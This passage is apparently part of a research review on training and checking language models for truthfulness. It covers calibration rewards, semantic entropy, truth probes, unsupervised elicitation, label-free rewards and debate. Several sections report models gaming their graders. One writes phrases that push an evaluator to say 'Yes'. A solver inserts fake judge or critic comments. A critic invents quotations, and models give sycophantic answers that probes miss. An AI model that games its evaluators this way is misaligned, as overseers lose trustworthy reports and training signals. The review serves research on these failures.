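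p[1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (p − c)².

As with forecasts, the model does best by stating its true confidence, because the last term disappears only when *c* equals *p*. It then scores *p*², which grows with *p*, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Without the points for correctness, a model could get a perfect Brier score by giving a deliberately absurd answer and saying it was 0% confident. Adding those points to the logarithmic score, another common measure of calibration, doesn't fully solve the problem, because that score's penalties have no upper limit. An honest model that is 50% sure would earn −0.19 on average, less than the 0 it would get for an absurd answer given with 0% confidence.

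The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small pretrained model, in two experiments, one using HotpotQA questions with some of the relevant paragraphs removed and the other using mathematics. They measured *calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

| Trained on | Tested on | Right-or-wrong reward: accuracy, calibration error | With the Brier score: accuracy, calibration error |
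|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0%, 37 points | 62.1%, 3 points |
| HotpotQA | Six other tests | 53.9%, 46 points | 56.2%, 21 points |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9%, 26 points | 72.7%, 10 points |
| Mathematics | Five other tests | 52.5%, 49 points | 50.9%, 25 points |

Training with the Brier score greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. But the gap between confidence and accuracy was still 21 to 25 points on unfamiliar kinds of questions, which would make a 99% confidence threshold meaningless. A hospital couldn't assume that a model calibrated on public trivia would be calibrated on drug interactions.

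Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. On HotpotQA, a randomly chosen correct answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 69% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if confidence were random. An operator who released only the most confident answers would therefore still release many wrong ones.

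### Labelling each step of the reasoning

A long answer usually mixes claims the model can make reliably with guesses, so a single confidence figure or "I don't know" for the whole answer is too crude. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) have the model judge each step of its reasoning before it writes the answer. They call this method *calibration-aware generation*.

They first collect a model's reasoning on several thousand questions, check the claims in each step against web searches, and label each step reliable or unreliable based on how many of its claims have support. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to remove or soften anything from an unreliable step. The model learns to imitate both the labels and the rewritten answers. When it later answers a new question, it labels its own steps without searching and leaves out claims from those it labels unreliable.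 In the pharmacist's case, it could keep the explanation of the interaction and drop a trial whose details it may have gotten wrong.

This raised Llama-3.1-8B's average F1 score across five tests of long answers from 61.5 to 71.8 out of 100, and Qwen3-14B's from 67.5 to 73.1. Training the models to refuse doubtful questions lowered the scores to 24.2 and 44.2, because a refusal also leaves out all the correct claims.

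Luo and colleagues also retrained models with two of the earlier rewards, the all-or-nothing reward and the one based on the share of supported claims. Both raised Llama-3.1-8B's score to about 68, but neither changed Qwen3-8B's score by more than half a point, although Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported large reductions in false claims for that model. The two teams used different measures and training questions, but the contrast is reason to doubt that any of these gains would carry over unchanged to a hospital.

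In a sample of 1,000 rewritten answers, 79.8% of claims were supported, up from 67.8% before rewriting. The model therefore learned to imitate answers in which about a fifth of the claims still lacked support.

Giving the model documents helped more than this training did. On biographies, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 43.5 to 54.7 with training alone, to 87.6 with retrieved documents alone, and to 89.9 with both. When a model doesn't know a date, training can teach it to leave the date out, but a document can supply it.

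### What the checker misses

All of these rewards treat the checker's verdict as the truth, and checkers follow different rules when the evidence doesn't mention a claim. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues count a claim as a success only if the documents support it, so the model loses points for a true fact that the search misses. A model trained this way will tend to avoid facts that few people have written about, such as a recent warning about a rarely used drug.

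Chen, Asai and colleagues penalise only contradictions, so a model isn't penalised for stating true but obscure facts, or for many of the things it invents. If it cites an invented trial or court case, the checker is unlikely to find a web page denying that it exists, so it may find nothing wrong and give full marks. A hospital or law firm using this reward should add a separate check that every cited source exists.

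Even rare mistakes by the checker matter in a long answer. Suppose a checker judges each claim separately, wrongly rejects 2% of true claims and misses 20% of false ones. Under the all-or-nothing reward, a perfect fifty-claim review would pass only 36% of the time. A review with one false claim would pass about 7% of the time, and "I don't know" would always pass. The reward would therefore favor abstaining even when the model could write a perfect review.

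Human checks of these systems are limited. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did not have people verify the answers, citing a cost of about $4 per answer. They used different programs for training and testing, which makes it less likely that the model merely learned to exploit one checker, but two programs can miss the same errors.

Training can also reinforce errors in the evidence used to check answers. If nobody recorded a patient's blood thinner, a checker that relies on the record will reward the model for answering that the patient takes none and penalise it for answering that the patient might take one.

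## Can a model be made truthful where nobody can check the answer?

Researchers cannot yet reliably make a model truthful where nobody can check the answer. They can make models more truthful without labels on test questions, but every method assumes a link between some measurable signal and the truth, and each of these assumptions fails in known cases.

Suppose a patient takes five medicines in a combination that no trial has covered, and a pharmacist asks a language model whether adding an antibiotic is safe. No expert or document has the answer, and if the patient bled weeks later, the bleed could have other causes. The developer therefore can't tell which answer to reward in training. The model may still represent the right answer internally, because it learned from thousands of papers how the body breaks down each drug. But training rewarded it for answers that raters or automatic checkers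 accepted, and here they would accept a plausible mistake.

Some methods read a signal from the model to estimate whether an answer is true, and others turn such a signal into a training reward. Neither kind can supply knowledge that the model lacks. If the model represents a dangerous combination as safe, these methods can at best produce a false answer that matches the model's own representation, or a warning that the model is guessing.

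### Do repeated answers agree?

A model that is guessing often gives a different answer each time. When researchers asked a model which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, it sometimes gave the right variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measurement:

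1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A second model judges this, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer.
3. Estimate the probability P(c) of each group c, for example from its share of the ten answers, and compute the *semantic entropy*, −Σ P(c) ln P(c).

If all ten answers are "not safe", the semantic entropy is 0. It is 0.33 if nine are "not safe" and one is "safe", and 0.69 if they split evenly. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested, which compares two answers, is a simpler version of the same idea.

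Researchers often test such a score by measuring its *AUROC*, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores get 0.5 and perfect ones get 1. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79. A version that measured variation in wording rather than meaning averaged 0.69, as did a classifier trained on labelled examples.

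Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give misconceptions learned from training text as an example. If the model learned the old leaflet's claim that the antibiotic is safe and answers "safe" ten times out of ten, the semantic entropy is 0.

The models in that study are old, and a newer test found another weakness. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured semantic entropy on false claims in long answers from four small models. False claims that directly followed another false claim were nearly four times as common as those that began a run, but their scores were 28–34% lower. Chakrabarti attributes this to the model continuing from its first falsehood and quickly becoming less uncertain. A model that has just invented a clinical trial might then give the trial's size and results with little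 uncertainty.

### Reading truth from a model's activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every word. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. Researchers collect statements they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and record the activations h at the end of each one. They then fit weights w so that

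p = σ(w · h)

is close to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights point in a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a *truth direction*.

For questions that nobody can check, a probe has to work on statements unlike the ones it learned from. Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that probes could do this. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared their results with a classifier that saw only the wording of the statements. Probes trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, where the wording-only classifier got 49%, so the probes had found something beyond wording. But when the training statements were only of the form "x is larger than y", the probe for a 13-billion-parameter model was right about 7% of "smaller than" statements.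 A score that far below chance suggests this probe had learned the order of the numbers instead of whether the statement was true.

A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four small models. In the early layers of the model they examined most closely, a probe trained on plain statements about cities misclassified almost every negated statement, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." This problem did not occur in the middle layers. The probes were reliable mainly when checking a statement meant recalling a fact. They failed when it meant computing and storing intermediate results, as in counting or arithmetic with several operations. The pharmacist's question about five medicines probably requires several such steps.

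Probes have also missed lies that please the user. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Probes trained on one of five kinds of truth, such as facts about the world or events in novels, worked well on the other four. But when the model had changed its answer to match a user's stated belief, the probes' AUROC was about 0.55, barely better than chance.

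Post-training seems to contribute to this problem. In the same family of models, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers from the pretrained model but 0.62 on those from the post-trained model. A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did well on each kind, so the model contained a usable general signal. But finding that signal required examples of sycophantic lies, and developers can only collect examples of the kinds of falsehood they already know about.

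*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found a similar pattern. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other question sets. Training on several sets together raised the scores of three instruction-tuned models by 23 to 42 percentage points on two of those sets.

### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a truth direction with no labels at all. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, uses the fact that a claim and its negation can't both be true. For each yes-or-no question, they write one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No", and record the activations for both. They subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The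 probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", and training minimises

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises probabilities near 50%, because a probe that always gave 50% would satisfy the first term.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
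| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.0025 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.71 |

Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the total unchanged, so the method sorts answers into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored the method using whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. This requires labels, although they also described a way to choose without them.

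On ten sets of questions, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When a misleading prompt showed one model a series of wrong answers, the model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. These results were promising evidence that a model could represent a better answer than the one it gave.

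Burns and colleagues assumed that few features other than truth would reverse between a claim and its negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the loss function without tracking truth. The probe can instead track any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it mentions a drug whose name begins with A, by setting p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 if the question has the feature, and the reverse if it doesn't. The probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero, its minimum. The theorem shows that the loss allows such a probe, but not that training will find one.

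In experiments, training often produced a probe that detected some other feature of the prompt instead of the correct answer. When researchers randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts about film reviews, the probe's accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to 50%. In many runs, it instead identified the added word every time. In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probe learned to predict what Alice thought.

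*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the method implicitly assumes truth is the most salient feature left once it has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No". These experiments broke that assumption. A hospital record often contains a senior doctor's opinion, which could have the same effect as Alice's.

### From easy questions to hard ones

When nobody can label the hard questions, people can usually label easier ones. *Easy-to-hard generalisation* means training a model or probe on easy questions in the hope that it will also give true answers to hard ones. A developer might train a model on pairs of drugs with well-known interactions, then ask it about a patient's five medicines. The model could learn to report what it represents as true, which would carry over to the harder question, or it could learn to report what a competent pharmacist would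 accept. Both would earn the same reward on the easy questions.

*Internal coherence maximization* instead labels the hard questions by searching for a set of true and false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. For instance, if "A slows the breakdown of B" is labelled true, the model should easily predict that "A raises the level of B" is also true. In earlier work, fine-tuning a model on such labels worked as well as fine-tuning it on correct ones when the training set was small. However, labels that all follow from a mistaken but coherent theory would pass the same test.

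### Three conditions that break the methods

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, tested whether such methods work under conditions common in real questions. The researchers gave each method unlabelled examples of a hard task, labelled examples of an easy one, or both. They used the hard task's true labels only to choose which end of a probe's scale meant "true" and to grade the results. The methods included contrast-consistent search, several other ways of finding a direction without labels, and a probe trained on easy number comparisons. Another method, similar to internal coherence maximization but needing less compute, has the model repeatedly relabel examples using its own previous labels. All the experiments used pretrained Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters.

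**Another feature is more salient than truth.** The researchers showed a model two solutions to a school mathematics problem, one of them correct, and told it which answer a professor had given. The professor's answer matched the correct solution only half the time. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when the researchers instead changed the punctuation of one solution, and less than 2 when they changed its tense, probably because those features are less salient to the model.

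They also used politicians' statements, each with one label for factual correctness and an unrelated one for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, almost every method still produced labels that matched political leaning better than correctness. Only groups of probes built from the main directions of variation avoided this. In a third test, on online comments, most methods tended to detect toxicity even when the prompt asked about sexual content.

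A developer without labels can't tell how many of the training examples are true, so one class may be rare or missing. Contrast-consistent search did significantly worse when every mathematics solution in its training set was correct than when the set was balanced. Surprisingly, when every solution was wrong, it did as well as on the balanced set or better.

The researchers then tested how well the methods separated safe sequences of computer commands from harmful ones when 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe. Only the probe trained on number comparisons had an AUROC above 0.75, and only with the larger model, where it reached 0.87. With the smaller model, it reached 0.67. This probe wasn't trained on the command sequences, so their imbalance couldn't affect it.

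Even an AUROC of 0.87 would be poor for a hospital. Suppose 100 of 10,000 drug combinations are dangerous, and a probe's scores for safe and dangerous combinations follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold low enough to catch 90 of the dangerous ones would also flag about 3,700 safe ones.

**The model has no well-defined answer.** The researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no objective answer. A good method should score correct solutions high, wrong solutions low and opinions in between. The researchers measured what share of the spread in scores came from the mathematics. The share would approach 100% if a method gave every opinion the same middling score, and would be 50% if its scores for opinions were as spread out as its scores for mathematics. No method reached 60%, although some separated right solutions from wrong ones with an AUROC above 0.8.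 A hospital could expect the same false confidence when it asks whether a treatment is worth its risk.

No method performed reliably on any of the three challenges. Canavan and colleagues then tried two ways of combining methods. They trained one probe on both the contrast-consistent loss and labelled easy examples, hoping the easy labels would rule out irrelevant features. They also pooled up to 256 probes, weighting each by its agreement with the others or by its performance on easy questions. Some combinations performed better in the presence of salient features such as political leaning, but none solved the problem.

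The study left out methods that fine-tune the whole model, which might do better, and its mixture of mathematics and politics is artificial. But the risk of silent failure it describes applies more widely, because developers can measure these methods only where labels exist. If a method fails on questions nobody can check, the failure may go unnoticed until someone is harmed.

### Rewards that need no labels

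A signal that works fairly well as a detector can fail as a training reward, because training favors answers that exploit its weaknesses. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) asked an evaluating model "Is the answer correct?" and used the logarithm of its probability of "Yes" as the reward. In the main experiment, the model being trained evaluated its own answers. Its accuracy on school mathematics nevertheless rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did with a reward based on true answers.

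When training continued for much longer, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", which made the evaluator more likely to answer "Yes". Averaging the verdicts of four different models didn't prevent the drop, because the same phrases worked on most of them.

A few true labels did help. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the correct answer for 10% of the training questions, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. This could greatly reduce the number of answers experts need to check. But the labelled questions came from the same set as the rest, which is impossible when nobody can check any of the answers in that set. A hospital would have to label easier questions instead, and the model might learn to treat those differently.

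*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) rewards a model for writing words to which a second model assigns a high probability, instead of using the second model's verdict on the answer. A word with a 50% probability earns ln 0.5, or −0.69, and a word with a 1% probability earns −4.6. Two judging models preferred the trained models' answers to those of the untrained versions, with win rates between 52.5% and 71.4%.

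These win rates measure what judges prefer, not truth. Part of the gain also didn't come from the second model's knowledge. One trained model still won 55.8% of comparisons when the second model had random weights and so knew nothing, compared with 59–70% when it had trained weights. Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that the reward measures how unsurprising an answer is, not whether it is correct. It may therefore favor a popular misconception over a drug warning issued after the models were trained.

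Another approach rewards answers that are more common than predicted. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, had a model answer each question many times and, each time, predict what share of all its responses would give each answer. If 60% of the responses are "not safe" but the typical prediction was 40%, each "not safe" response gets a reward of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, plus a score for the accuracy of its own prediction. The method adapts the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec invented in 2004 to encourage honest answers in surveys.

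Training cut the share of true-or-false answers that the model changed under user pressure from 23% to 4%, and raised its accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%. That is a large improvement for a reward that never uses the right answer. But the reward is mathematically defined with the model's own belief as the target, so it should help when the model abandons a correct belief to please someone, as in many of the sycophancy failures described earlier, and do little when the belief is wrong.

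### Debate as a training signal

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* for cases where a judge can't tell whether an answer is right. One model gives an answer, a second tries to point out what is wrong with it, and the judge decides which model wins. The researchers hoped that a judge who couldn't find a real flaw unaided could recognise it when the second model pointed it out.

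Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to play both solver and critic on hard mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge read the problem, the solution and the critique, then voted eight times. If six votes went to the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

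Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell, and it began adding comments to its solutions written as if by the judge or the critic. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of solutions contained such comments. This kind of cheating may have spread so quickly because pretending to be the judge can work on any problem, while a mathematical technique helps with only some.

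| Training reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and true answers. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. This matters because a developer without labels can't see when accuracy peaks, and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

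The result depended on limiting each critique to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge tended to favour longer ones. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will by default produce models that fool the judge, unless developers restrict the players. When they weakened the judge, the critic began to invent quotations from the solver's work, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate and partly made up for its weakness.

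Kenton and colleagues also trained the critic alone, using the true answers. When they rewarded it for correctly labelling solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do this reasonably well. When they rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too erratic or too slow to change its verdict. A critic that can recognise a wrong answer may therefore fail to convince the judge, and debate needs a critic that can do both.

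Other recent results are mixed. In a 2026 study by Wells and others, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, debate training also made answers more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Both studies used mathematics, where a judge can check a disputed step by working through it. A judge without access to a medical trial can't check a critic's objection that the trial excluded patients on blood thinners.

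### What each method takes for granted

| Method | Assumption | A hospital case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Wrong answers vary from one attempt to the next | The model learned an old leaflet's error and repeats it every time |
| Truth probes | The direction that separates known truths from falsehoods also works on new claims | The model agrees with a pharmacist's mistaken belief |
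| Contrast-consistent search | Truth is the most salient feature that reverses under negation | The record contains a senior doctor's opinion |
| Easy-to-hard generalisation | What earns rewards on easy questions is truth, and not an expert's approval | Experts share a mistake about an untested combination |
| Mutual consistency | The most coherent set of labels is the true one | An outdated theory explains all the cases neatly |
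| Meta-evaluation | The evaluator accepts true answers more readily than false ones, even after long training | The model learns phrases that reassure the evaluator |
| Cross-model entropy | True answers are less surprising to another model | A regulator has just reversed its advice |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | The model's honest belief is correct | The model has never learned about the interaction |
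| Debate | The judge can tell real flaws from invented ones | The critic cites a trial that the judge can't read |

Researchers can test all of these assumptions on questions with known answers, but they must then assume that the results carry over to questions without known answers. This last assumption is most doubtful for the hardest questions, which differ most from the ones people can label.

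Different methods can agree and still be wrong, because a common error in the training text can make all of them wrong at once. Combining methods helps only if they fail on different questions, and checking whether they do requires labelled examples.
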